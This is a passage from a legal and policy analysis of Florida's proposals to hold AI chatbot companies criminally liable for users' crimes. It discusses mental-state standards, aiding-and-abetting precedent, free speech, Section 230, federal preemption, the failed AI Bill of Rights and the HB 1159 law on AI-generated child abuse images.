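Uthmeier says criminal penalties designed for companies are still lacking. He also complained in September that nobody had alerted the police to Ikner's questions. He has been less clear about why the aiding and abetting law he cited in April is not enough. If that law covers OpenAI's conduct, his prosecutors can already charge the company. Asking for a new crime suggests he has some doubt that it does, although he may only want heavier penalties and a clearer rule.

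Even if the Legislature in 2027 passes everything Uthmeier has asked for, prosecutors will have to rely on the older law for the cases that prompted his proposal, the Florida State shooting and the University of South Florida killings. The U.S. and Florida constitutions both forbid the state to punish conduct that was not a crime when it happened.

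## Legal questions a bill would have to answer

Florida's existing law on aiding and abetting, section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, *Principal in first degree* (2024), covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime that someone then commits or attempts. The law doesn't mention intent, and neither did the Florida Attorney General's Office when it summarized the law in April.

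Jurors do have to consider intent, though. The standard jury instruction, which a Florida District Court of Appeal (2013) quoted, requires a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done". The defendant must also have done or said something that was meant to help or encourage the crime and did. A company would nearly always win under this test, which is probably the best argument for a new offense. A new offense could require a lesser mental state than intent, and choosing that mental state is the drafter's most important decision.

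As of 5 December 2026, a search had found no lawyer's published analysis of the September proposal. The arguments for and against each choice therefore come from related laws, lawsuits over chatbots and general criminal law.

### Strict liability, negligence, recklessness or knowledge

In a hypothetical case, Northgate trains a model and licenses it to Tidewell, which sells a household-help app built on it. A user asks the app how to lift a stuck patio door off its track, whether a dog can set off a motion sensor and what time the high school football game ends. Homeowners often ask such questions, but this user burgles a house during the game.

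Northgate's tests had shown that the model sometimes helped with break-ins when a user split the plan into harmless-looking questions. Northgate warned its customers and gave them a filter that checks whole conversations. Tidewell ran no tests and switched the filter off because it slowed the app. Nobody at either company saw the conversation before the burglary.

The burglar is guilty regardless of the bill's rules for companies. If a court accepts that the app took part in the burglary, the companies' guilt depends on the mental state the bill requires. The outcomes in this table are inferences from general criminal law, since no court has decided such a case.

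| What prosecutors must prove | Northgate (trained the model) | Tidewell (sold the app) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: no mental state at all | Guilty | Guilty |
| Negligence: it failed to take reasonable care | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Recklessness: it knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Probably not guilty | Guilty if a responsible person there read the warning |
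| Knowledge that the product sometimes helps burglars | Guilty | Guilty if a responsible person there read the warning |
| Knowledge of this burglary | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Strict liability would be the easiest rule to enforce, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what anyone at the company knew. Legislatures already use something close to it for food and drugs. In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, without requiring proof that he had knowingly done wrong. But his fine was only $250, and Uthmeier wants heavy penalties. Northgate would also be as guilty as a company that had never tested anything, so its safest course would be to make the model refuse questions about patio doors.

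Leaving the mental state out of the bill would not necessarily create strict liability. Florida courts generally assume that legislators intend to require some guilty knowledge for a serious crime unless the text clearly rules it out. If the bill said only that a chatbot "participates", judges would have to decide what mental state the crime requires.

A negligence standard would separate the two companies in a way that many people would find fair. The usual objection is that ordinary carelessness belongs in civil court. A drafter might want to borrow the term "culpable negligence" from Florida's manslaughter law, where it means gross and flagrant carelessness.

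Jurors would also need to know what a careful chatbot company does. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, describes one possible list of precautions from Vandana Joshi's lawsuit over her husband's death in the Florida State shooting. Joshi argues that OpenAI could have used better filters, had people review alarming conversations, arranged independent audits and paused releases when tests revealed a risk. A bill could adopt a similar list, although the list might be out of date within a year or two.

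Recklessness is an intermediate standard that fits a company that reads a warning and ignores it. But Tidewell might escape conviction because nobody there opened Northgate's documentation. Courts can treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it, but people usually fail to read a manual out of laziness. A bill could address this by requiring safety tests and separately punishing companies that skip them.

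The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, takes this middle course. The Senate Judiciary Committee has approved it, and it includes civil and criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per violation, according to The Blaze's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech*. As introduced, it would punish a company that knows, or recklessly disregards, that its chatbot encourages suicide or imminent violence, among other harms. That is narrower than the September proposal because it wouldn't cover a chatbot that only answered a question about a patio door.

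If the bill requires knowledge, the drafter has to specify what the company must know, because the test may be less strict for prosecutors than it sounds. If the company only has to know that its product sometimes helps burglars, Northgate is guilty because it ran tests, and other developers would have a reason to stop testing. The drafter could avoid this by limiting the crime to companies that knew of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps against it, which would give Northgate a good defense.

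Tennessee's SB 1493, as introduced, instead made it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide or homicide. Neither Northgate nor Tidewell would be guilty under that wording, and few real companies would be.

A law could also punish a company for failing to report a danger it knows about. Rinkerman cites Gree, whose dehumidifiers caught fire. Federal law required the companies selling them to report the defect immediately, but two executives kept selling them for at least six months without doing so. Gree USA pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine as part of a $91 million settlement of the criminal case, and the executives got prison sentences of 38 and 40 months. Prosecutors in such a case don't have to show that the company took part in anyone else's crime. Rinkerman offers Gree only as an illustration, and the comparison is limited because a chatbot that explains patio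 doors may be working as it should, while a dehumidifier that catches fire is plainly defective.

### What counts as aiding a crime

A sponsor might well use CBS News's phrase "aid or abet" in the bill. The Supreme Court considered what those words mean in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal antiterrorism law, arguing that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms.

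The justices ruled unanimously against the family. The ruling's official summary describes aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing. Someone who delivers mail that happens to help a criminal doesn't meet that test. The companies had treated ISIS much like any other user, and the justices found no duty to cut off customers who used the platforms for illegal purposes.

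Florida could argue that ChatGPT differs from Twitter because it wrote replies to the accused Florida State gunman, while Twitter passed on other people's posts. The family also didn't allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the nightclub attack, or that the companies had encouraged ISIS, whereas Uthmeier's office says the accused gunman used ChatGPT in his planning. The justices noted that courts often weigh help and knowledge together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. Florida might therefore need less proof of what the company knew if the chatbot had a long conversation tailored to one person's plan.

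Some proof would still be necessary. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss Joshi's suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

An abettor can be liable without knowing every detail. The justices drew on a 1983 case about a woman who kept the books for the burglar she lived with. She was liable for a killing he committed during a burglary, though she hadn't known about it in advance. But she had knowingly helped one criminal for years, while Tidewell sold the same app to thousands of honest homeowners.

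*Taamneh* was a civil case about a federal law, so it doesn't stop Florida from defining a new crime differently. But if the bill uses "aid or abet" without defining it, defense lawyers will cite the ruling. Creating a duty to cut off dangerous users would not be enough either, because the justices wrote that even such a duty would not have made the companies' inaction aiding and abetting. Legislators would have to make breaking the duty a separate crime.

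### Whose knowledge and whose act

A company's knowledge has to come from its people, and the relevant facts may be spread among them. Suppose a junior engineer at Tidewell read Northgate's warning, but the manager who switched off the filter never heard about it. In 1987 a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different bank employees knew. If Florida followed that approach, Tidewell would probably be reckless. For serious crimes, the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have borrowed from, generally requires that the board or a senior manager authorized or recklessly tolerated the offense, so under that rule Tidewell would probably be innocent.

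The senior manager rule favors large companies, where executives can be several levels removed from the employees who learn of problems. But combining all employees' knowledge can convict a company in which no single person was to blame. One compromise would be to count what employees responsible for safety knew, even if they didn't tell their bosses. This would cover some of the people on the staff lists Florida demanded from OpenAI, and Tidewell could not avoid it by keeping its executives uninformed.

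A supplier's knowledge can also matter when another company builds on its technology. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a civil case that Rinkerman discusses, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted the maker of the Character.AI chatbots. She alleged that Google's own research had revealed the dangers of its models and that it had supplied computing power the startup couldn't do without. The judge had to assume these allegations were true rather than decide whether they were. By the same reasoning, Northgate would face more legal risk if it had tailored its model to Tidewell's app than if it sold the same access to any paying customer.

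The harder question is whether a chatbot's answer can count as the company's act. A bill could treat the answer as though an employee had given it, which would prevent the company from blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger, but that was a civil claim about the price of a ticket. In a criminal case, the company's liability would normally depend on the employee's guilty mind as well as the employee's act, and the law doesn't recognize a chatbot as having a guilty mind.

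The other approach is to treat the chatbot's answer as a result of things people did, such as releasing the model or switching off the filter. Prosecutors could then examine a human decision and apply the ordinary rules of corporate criminal liability. This would be more work for them, but it seems safer for a drafter because a court wouldn't have to decide what a chatbot knows or wants.

Some critics would hold the user responsible. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, approved of a judge holding two New York lawyers responsible for a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could and should have checked them. But blaming the user doesn't settle whether the company also did something wrong, because the law on aiding crimes assumes that two people can be guilty of the same crime.

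### Free speech

A law that punishes companies for what their chatbots say would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. The leading Florida ruling is again *Garcia*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The judge agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

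The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and people on social media, which courts have protected. Conway found that it hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who questioned in a 2024 social media case whether a platform makes an expressive choice of its own when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

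TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that a model's output shouldn't qualify as speech because it lacks human intent and expressive purpose. Garcia's lawyers took a similar position. The company replied that it didn't need to show that it intended to convey a particular message because the output was "pure speech", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

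The digital rights group EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that chatbot output can reflect the choices of the people who make and use it, and stressed the user's right to receive information. EFF warned that without any protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. The argument about the user's right is strong, and the point about intent doesn't really answer it, since a reader can have an interest in a text whether or not its source meant anything by it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticized the ruling.

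Conway's decision is weaker support for Florida than it first appears. As Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Conway's heading on speech includes the words "at this stage", which left her free to decide the other way later. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes the company's attempt to appeal early, which Conway refused to allow. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. According to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, a Georgia state judge seemed to take a friendlier view of chatbot speech in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Neither Conway's ruling nor the Georgia one binds other judges.

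The next decision may come in Joshi's suit, where OpenAI and the widow disagree about the First Amendment. As of 5 December 2026, a search had found no ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit.

Even if chatbot output is speech, Florida can punish some of it. The First Amendment doesn't protect a person who deliberately talks a friend through a burglary. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed a civil suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed closely. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals, and a chatbot company would not concede that.

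The choice of mental state also affects free speech. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The justices feared that sellers would offer only books they had inspected, which would limit what the public could read. Strict liability could similarly lead chatbot companies to block lawful questions to be safe. A law that required recklessness or knowledge would be easier to defend, and easier still if it punished a decision about safety, such as switching off a filter, rather than the chatbot's answer.

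### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Someone defamed on Facebook, for example, can usually sue the author of the post but not Facebook. Making the offense a crime wouldn't help Florida avoid this law, because Section 230 exempts federal criminal law but overrides conflicting state laws, including criminal ones, except in some sex trafficking cases.

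It protects a company for information that someone else provided, but not for material that the company helped create or develop, even in part. Joshi argues that OpenAI loses this protection because ChatGPT reasons, analyzes and talks to users, rather than just storing what other people wrote. OpenAI could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and answers users' prompts. Joshi's argument seems better, because a search engine shows a page that someone else wrote, but no one had written ChatGPT's reply before ChatGPT generated it.

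Reason took the opposite view, citing a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, published by Hawley's office, the bill would remove AI companies' Section 230 immunity in civil claims and criminal prosecutions that involve generative AI. Reason asked why the senators would bother if no immunity existed. But legislators often write bills to settle a doubtful point, so the bill is weak evidence of what current law means.

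The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether Section 230 protects AI-generated text. The justices declined to define the law's scope in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case to *Taamneh*, as Howe (2023) reported in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*. During the argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text an AI system generates would fall outside the protection. The remark has no legal force, though it suggests that at least one justice was skeptical of protecting such text.

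Section 230 could protect some of the companies in the burglary example but not others. Northgate's model generated the answers, so Northgate would have trouble arguing that they came from someone else. Tidewell could argue that they came from Northgate, and an app store would have an even stronger claim. Tidewell's argument would be weaker if it had written instructions that shaped the answers. Although the September proposal covers companies that merely distribute a chatbot, federal law may protect some of them.

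Florida can't amend Section 230, but its bill could focus on a company's own conduct, such as testing, warnings and safety settings. Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia* when she allowed product liability claims over defects in the app but not over the ideas it expressed. The distinction is hard to apply because the usual evidence that a filter was defective is the answer it let through.

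### Preemption

Besides Section 230, Florida has to consider possible future federal action. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to Martinez's *Mind the Gap*, under the order the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force and the Commerce Department are to examine state AI laws for conflicts with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Martinez points out, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

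The order anticipates challenges to state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The September proposal wouldn't explicitly require this, but a company that feared prosecution for truthfully answering a question about the busiest hour at a student union would probably train its chatbot to refuse. Federal lawyers could argue that the law pressures companies to alter truthful outputs. Florida could reply that refusing to answer isn't the same as giving a false answer, and that states have traditionally been responsible for punishing crime.

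The order also tells officials to recommend a federal law overriding state AI rules, while leaving state child safety laws alone. That exception might protect a Florida offense covering chatbots that harm children, but not one covering chatbots that help with a burglary or with a shooting planned by an adult. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. In a passage that Rinkerman quotes, it called for a federal framework to prevent a "fragmented patchwork" of state rules "while respecting federalism and State rights", wording that both supporters and opponents of a Florida law could cite.

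Another proposal, the Trump America AI Act, would leave Florida more room to legislate. The discussion draft, from March 2026, would make developers and the companies that deploy AI responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. It would override certain state AI rules but let states provide stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Florida could argue that a criminal penalty is a stronger protection, but the companies would presumably answer that it is a different kind of rule.

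As of 5 December 2026, a search had found no report that Congress had passed this draft, the GUARD Act or the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. The threat of federal action can still affect votes in the Florida Legislature, where the House deferred to the federal government over the AI Bill of Rights in 2026. If Congress later barred states from punishing AI developers for their users' crimes, Florida could no longer enforce an offense of that kind, even one already in law. A drafter could limit what is lost by putting the rules on medical advice, illegal images and other crimes in separate sections, so that a court could strike down one and leave the others in force.

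## The AI Bill of Rights that the House would not pass

The closest precedent for the September proposal is the AI Bill of Rights, Governor DeSantis's 2026 package of AI rules. The Senate passed it in March and again in April, with three votes against it in total. The House never voted on it because then-Speaker Daniel Perez thought the federal government should handle AI. A bill based on the September proposal would also need the Speaker's support, but Perez no longer holds that office.

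DeSantis introduced the package on 4 December 2025, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. Senator Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, filed it as SB 482 on 22 December, eleven days after President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. Jacksonville Today's *AI ‘Bill of Rights’ proposed in Florida Senate* (2025) quoted DeSantis arguing that his plans were consistent with even a broad reading of the order, and that Florida had a right to act regardless.

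### What the bill would have required

The Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), the text that senators passed in March, runs to 33 pages. It lists twelve rights, including the right to know whether one is talking to a machine. The list is mostly symbolic, because residents could exercise these rights only under existing law, and a closing clause rules out any new rights. The bill came closest to the September proposal with the right to legal protection from crimes such as fraud and stalking, whether or not the criminal used AI, but that right would not have changed existing law.

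The strictest enforceable rules covered companion chatbots. Platforms would have needed a parent's consent before anyone under 18 could have an account. Parents could have read every conversation, limited their child's hours, cut off contact with other users and closed the account. Platforms would also have had to alert parents if the child wrote about wanting to hurt themselves or someone else. Many parents would have welcomed these powers, but teenagers who were afraid of their parents would have lost a private place to ask for help.

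The app would have to remind him at the start and at least once an hour that the chatbot isn't human and that he should take a break. It would also need reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual material that Florida law treats as harmful to minors.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT would have counted as a companion chatbot. The bill defines one as a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a personal dialogue. It excludes smart speakers, customer service bots, chatbots that discuss only a video game or theme park, and chatbots used only for purposes such as research or technical help. ChatGPT handles both personal conversations and tasks such as research, so OpenAI and the state would probably have argued in court about whether the definition covered it.

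Other rules would have applied to adults too. Anyone who offered a chatbot to Floridians would have had to tell users, at the start and every hour, that they weren't talking to a person. AI companies could have sold or disclosed users' personal information only after removing whatever linked it to an individual. Advertisers would have needed consent to use an AI-generated likeness of someone.

The bill would have barred state and local governments from buying AI products from companies based in a "foreign country of concern" or controlled by its government. Florida law puts seven countries in that group, including China and Russia. The bill would also have required schools to notify parents before giving students AI learning tools and let them opt out.

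### Who would have enforced it

The Department of Legal Affairs, which the attorney general heads, would have enforced the rules on chatbots and data. The bill would therefore have given Uthmeier new powers over AI companies months before he asked for criminal penalties. The remedies differed between parts of the bill.

| Part of the bill | Mental state required | Who could sue | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
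| Minors and companion chatbots | Knowing or reckless | The department, or someone acting for the minor | Up to $50,000 per violation to the state and $10,000 to the minor; punitive damages for a pattern of violations |
| Telling users they are talking to a machine | None stated | The department | Up to $50,000 per violation |
| Selling or disclosing personal data | None stated | The department | Up to $50,000 per violation |
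| AI-generated likenesses in advertising | None stated | The person shown, or that person's heirs or licensees | A court order, damages and punitive damages |

The $50,000 maximum is five times what the state can seek per willful violation under its general consumer protection law. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), written by committee staff in February, shows that Florida's 2024 law on children's social media accounts already included the penalties Leek proposed. Two technology industry groups challenged that law on free speech grounds. A federal judge blocked it in June 2025, but an appeals court let Florida enforce it from November while the case continued.

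The bill would have let the department give a violator 45 days to fix the problem. If the company proved that it had done so, the department could not sue over that violation. A companion chatbot platform that had knowingly disregarded a user's age would not get the extra time. The department could also refuse the extra time to any other company, after considering how often the company had broken the rules and how much danger it had caused.

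The department asked for $987,062 to hire four lawyers and two financial investigators to enforce the bill. That is a small team to police every company offering a chatbot in a state of more than 20 million people, and it would have spent much of its time sorting through complaints.

### How the bill changed in the Senate

The Senate Commerce and Tourism Committee approved the bill 10 to 0 on 21 January, according to the Florida Senate's official history, *CS/SB 482* (2026). Leek told members that day that the next version would have tighter definitions. Some people wanted him to add protections for workers who feared losing their jobs to AI, but he replied that the bill was about consumers and "not the universe of things that could be done".

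On 18 February the Appropriations Committee replaced the bill's entire text and approved the new version by 18 votes to 0, according to the Florida Senate's *Committee Vote Record* (2026). Most of the changes affecting companies were in their favor. The new version added the 45 days to fix violations and the theme park exemption, and it exempted chatbots that only a company's own employees use. It also let news organizations show AI-generated likenesses in some reports. The main addition that made the bill stricter was the section on schools.

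The full Senate took up the bill on 4 March and adopted two more amendments. A near-ban on AI learning tools before sixth grade is in the text that passed but not in the February staff analysis, so senators probably added it that day. Schools could still have used the tools in some cases, for example under staff supervision or to translate for students learning English. *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate* (Caputo, 2026) also dates the 45-day period to the floor vote, but the staff analysis lists it among February's changes.

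The Senate passed the bill 35 to 2. Both opponents, Erin Grall and Don Gaetz, were Republicans. Grall had voted for the bill in the Appropriations Committee two weeks earlier. On the floor she tried and failed to require schools to get a parent's permission before a student used an AI tool, instead of letting parents opt out, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026). She objected that the bill did too little, which would not necessarily hurt a tougher bill.

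### No vote in the House

Representative Alex Rizo had filed a matching bill, HB 1395, on 9 January. House leaders referred it to four committees, starting with the Information Technology Budget and Policy Subcommittee, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1395* (2026). None of the four held a hearing on it.

SB 482 reached the House on 5 March, eight days before the session ended. The last entry in its history is "Died in Messages", the stage where a bill from the other chamber waits until the leadership takes it up. The House didn't refer the bill to a committee or vote on its chatbot protections for children, so no one outside the chamber can tell how many representatives would have opposed them.

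Two narrower bills on companion chatbots died the same day. Representative Christine Hunschofsky, a Democrat from Parkland, had filed HB 659 on 4 December 2025, before Leek filed his bill. She wanted companies to check users' ages, warn that companion chatbots might not suit some minors and report to the attorney general's department. Her bill died in its first House subcommittee. A Democrat's bill has poor odds in a Republican chamber anyway, so its failure adds little to the evidence from the larger bill's failure.

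Senator Colleen Burton's SB 1344 would also have required age checks, which Leek's bill did not specify. SB 1344 died without a vote in the Commerce and Tourism Committee, which had unanimously approved SB 482. The members can hardly have objected to regulating companion chatbots, so they had probably settled on Leek's bill as the one to pass.

### The special session of April 2026

DeSantis got a second chance because he was already bringing legislators back to redraw congressional districts. In a proclamation filed on 15 April, DeSantis (2026) added AI to the subjects they could consider, along with a "medical freedom" bill that would make it easier for parents to refuse school vaccine requirements. The session was to run from 28 April to 1 May.

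By then Uthmeier's office was investigating OpenAI over the Florida State shooting. DeSantis referred to the shooting as he pressed the House to pass the AI Bill of Rights, although the bill would have done very little about a case like that one. At a press conference in Jacksonville days before the session, he predicted that voters would ask representatives why they were "siding with big tech", according to Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026).

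Senator Jason Brodeur, the president pro tempore, refiled the package as SB 2-D on 24 April. He told colleagues it was the same bill they had already passed, according to *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026). The Senate skipped the committee stage and approved it 37 to 1 on 28 April, the first day of the session.

Perez had already ended its chances that morning, minutes after the House convened, when he told members that the House would not take up AI or vaccines because no one had filed bills on either subject before the session. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) added "in the House" to his statement, because Brodeur's bill had been filed in the Senate four days earlier.

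This was a weak reason, because any of the 120 representatives could have filed a bill in the 13 days after DeSantis added the subject. DeSantis complained that none had. The House could also have considered SB 2-D once the Senate passed it, but House leaders sent it to the subcommittee that had held HB 1395 all winter. It died there a day later, on 29 April, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026).

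Grall cast the only Senate vote against SB 2-D. She said it weakened protections for parents and gave people no right to sue. The second point was not entirely accurate if the text was unchanged, since the companion chatbot rules would have let someone sue on behalf of a minor. But it was accurate for the rules on data and on telling users they are talking to a machine, which only the state could have enforced.

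She also called an advertising campaign for the bill "despicable" because it portrayed opponents as Jeffrey Epstein sympathizers, according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). DeSantis had shared the advertising that morning, but it seems unlikely to have won over the representatives he still needed.

### Why Perez refused

Outside the chamber, Perez had been giving a broader reason since the winter. In February he told reporters that the federal government had "first dibs" on AI, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. In March he said the White House would get involved at the right time to protect children. After the House opened its special session in April, he called AI a national security concern bigger than any one state and said he expected Congress to deal with it soon.

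Representative Anna Eskamani, an Orlando Democrat, predicted that day that the federal government would not act. As of 5 December 2026, more than seven months later, she appeared to be right about the AI liability bills described earlier.

Perez also relied on Trump's executive order. Before the special session, he said he saw no mandate in it for states to take the initiative, according to News From The States' *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’*. But a state doesn't need a federal mandate to pass a law, and the order could not block one by itself.

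The White House may have pressed Perez directly. Unnamed sources told The Daily Signal in February that it had contacted him and his staff about opposing the bill. Anonymous claims are weaker evidence than a letter or a public statement, but these are consistent with a report from Utah. A child safety advocate there blamed a White House memo for killing an AI bill mid-session, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Still, Perez may have needed little persuading. He was already making the federal argument openly, and he had taken enough interest in AI to plan a week of House hearings on it in December.

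Another common explanation is Perez's feud with DeSantis. Perez had insisted on the House's independence since becoming Speaker, after years in which the chamber gave the governor most of what he wanted. The feud probably made it easier to refuse the bill, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the House took up DeSantis's congressional map in the same special session. *Weekly roundup* (Turner, 2026) reported that in June, representatives and senators spent only two days on his property tax proposal before sending it to voters.

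Bad relations between the two chambers also played a part in March. Florida TaxWatch (2026), a research group that follows state spending, reported that the chambers could not agree on a budget and that many priorities of the governor, the Senate and the House failed to pass. If this had been the main obstacle, the April session should have removed it, because legislators had only a few subjects to consider and the Senate had a finished bill ready on the first day.

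DeSantis blamed the "Big Tech cartel". The remarks that WLRN and WGCU quoted include no evidence that technology companies changed Perez's mind, although their influence is hard to rule out from public statements.

The federal argument is the best single explanation because it accounts for both refusals. Sam Garrison, who was due to succeed Perez as Speaker, made the same argument at Perez's side in April, saying he hoped and expected that the federal government would take the lead. His call for urgency as Speaker in November was a change after the House had deferred to Washington for two years, according to Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan.

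Perez argued about who should regulate AI and did not say in these remarks that the penalties were too harsh, so the House's refusal is poor evidence of how representatives would vote on criminal penalties. Under Perez, the House did pass HB 1159, on AI-generated sexual images of children, and a law making large data centers pay for their own electricity and water. He was evidently willing to let Florida protect utility customers and punish people who misuse AI, but not to let it write rules for chatbots. The September proposal falls between punishing misuse and regulating chatbots, since it would use criminal law against the companies that make or supply them.

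### The later sessions of 2026

Legislators met in two more special sessions that spring, but neither was about AI. The first opened on 12 May to finish the budget and a package of tax cuts. In *Special Session E Proclamation*, Albritton (2026), then Senate president, told senators how the chamber would restart its budget talks with the House. The second, which opened on 1 June, dealt with the property tax amendment. As of 5 December 2026, a search had found no AI bill in either session and no call for another session on the subject.

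DeSantis could still call a special session before he leaves office in January. In late November he was discussing one, but for laws to carry out the property tax amendment that voters had approved. Legislative leaders had shown little interest even in that, according to *Gov. DeSantis renews messaging on special session before he leaves office* (Waagmeester, 2026).

### How far the bill was from criminal liability

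The AI Bill of Rights would barely have applied to the case Uthmeier talks about most. The accused Florida State gunman was 20, so the rules on parental consent and alerts would not have covered him. ChatGPT would have had to remind him every hour that it wasn't human. The only limits on what a chatbot could tell a user concerned sexual material and minors, so the bill would not have stopped ChatGPT from answering his questions about guns and crowds.

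A company would have been liable for breaking the bill's rules even if no one was hurt. The state could have sued over an app that let a 15-year-old open an account without asking his parents, even if his chats were harmless. But the bill gave the state no new claim against a company whose app followed every rule and then helped an adult plan a robbery. The September proposal would reverse both results, because it would base the company's liability on its chatbot's part in a crime.

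The bill's civil penalties, however, could have reached $50,000 per violation, more than three times the $15,000 maximum in Florida's usual range of felony fines. A company that ignored the consent rule for 1,000 children could have faced $50 million in penalties if a court counted one violation per child and imposed the maximum for each. If Uthmeier mainly wanted money from AI companies, a revived civil bill might raise more than a new crime with ordinary fines.

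Uthmeier could not have used the bill to obtain a conviction, or the monitorship and suspension that might follow one. The bill was also written for violations that a company could usually correct. Forty-five days is a reasonable time to add a missing notice or delete a child's account, but a company can't undo its part in a killing.

A drafter could still reuse some of the bill, such as its "knowing or reckless" standard, which senators have twice approved for chatbot companies, though only in civil cases. The section on investigations would be harder to reuse because it would let a court order witnesses to give testimony that might incriminate them, but the state could not use that testimony against them in a criminal case. In a prosecution under the September proposal, Uthmeier's office might have to choose between hearing what a safety engineer knew and using it to charge that engineer.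 It could probably still use the testimony against the company, which has no right to refuse to incriminate itself.

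## HB 1159, the AI crime law that passed

HB 1159 was the AI crime bill that became law in 2026. It raised the maximum prison term for creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from 5 years to 15, and nobody in either chamber voted against it on the floor. The law targets people who make, send or keep the images. Prosecutors might be able to use part of it against a company that runs an image generator, though DeSantis presented it as a law about sex offenders.

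### What changed on 1 July 2026

Florida first criminalized AI-generated CSAM in 2024 through SB 1680, which made it a third-degree felony to knowingly possess such material or to intentionally create or view it. The definition covers a computer-made image of a fictitious person engaged in sexual conduct if a reasonable person would take the figure for a real child, so it probably excludes cartoons.

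A sexual AI image of a real child falls under the older laws on ordinary CSAM, which cover images altered to portray an "identifiable minor". If someone uses an app to put the face of a neighbor's daughter into a sexual picture, the law treats the result much like a photograph.

HB 1159 kept these definitions and changed the penalties. The maximum sentences below come from the Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

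| Act | Maximum before | Maximum from 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a realistic AI image of an invented child | 5 years and $5,000 | 15 years and $10,000 |
| Transmitting such an image | No separate offense | 15 years and $10,000 |
| Possessing or intentionally viewing such an image | 5 years and $5,000 | Unchanged |
| Possessing or intentionally viewing ordinary CSAM | 5 years and $5,000 | 15 years and $10,000 |

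The maximum sentences in the last two rows used to be the same. Now possessing a sexual photograph of a real child carries three times the maximum sentence for possessing a realistic image of an invented one. This gives prosecutors a reason to find out whether an image shows a real child, which complicates a claim by Sergeant Christopher King, a Gainesville detective, in The Alligator's *A new Florida law makes the creation of AI-generated sexual material* (2026). King said the law makes charging easier because police needn't determine whether an image was based on a real child, but the 2024 law already let them charge people over images of invented children.

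Few offenders are likely to get 15 years for creating an image. The Senate's matching bill, as filed, would have required at least five years in prison, but the House Judiciary Committee removed the mandatory minimums for creating and transmitting AI images from HB 1159. In *SB 1750*, its estimate of how the Senate bill would affect prisons, the Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research expected creation to become a level 4 offense on the state's ten-level severity scale. The incarceration rate for second-degree felonies at that level was 27.4 percent in the 2024–25 fiscal year.

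### From filing to signature in twelve weeks

Representative Berny Jacques, a Republican from Pinellas County, filed the bill on 7 January, and nine other representatives co-introduced it. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 19 to 0 on 26 February, and the full House passed it 105 to 0 on 3 March, according to the official history in the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 1159* (2026).

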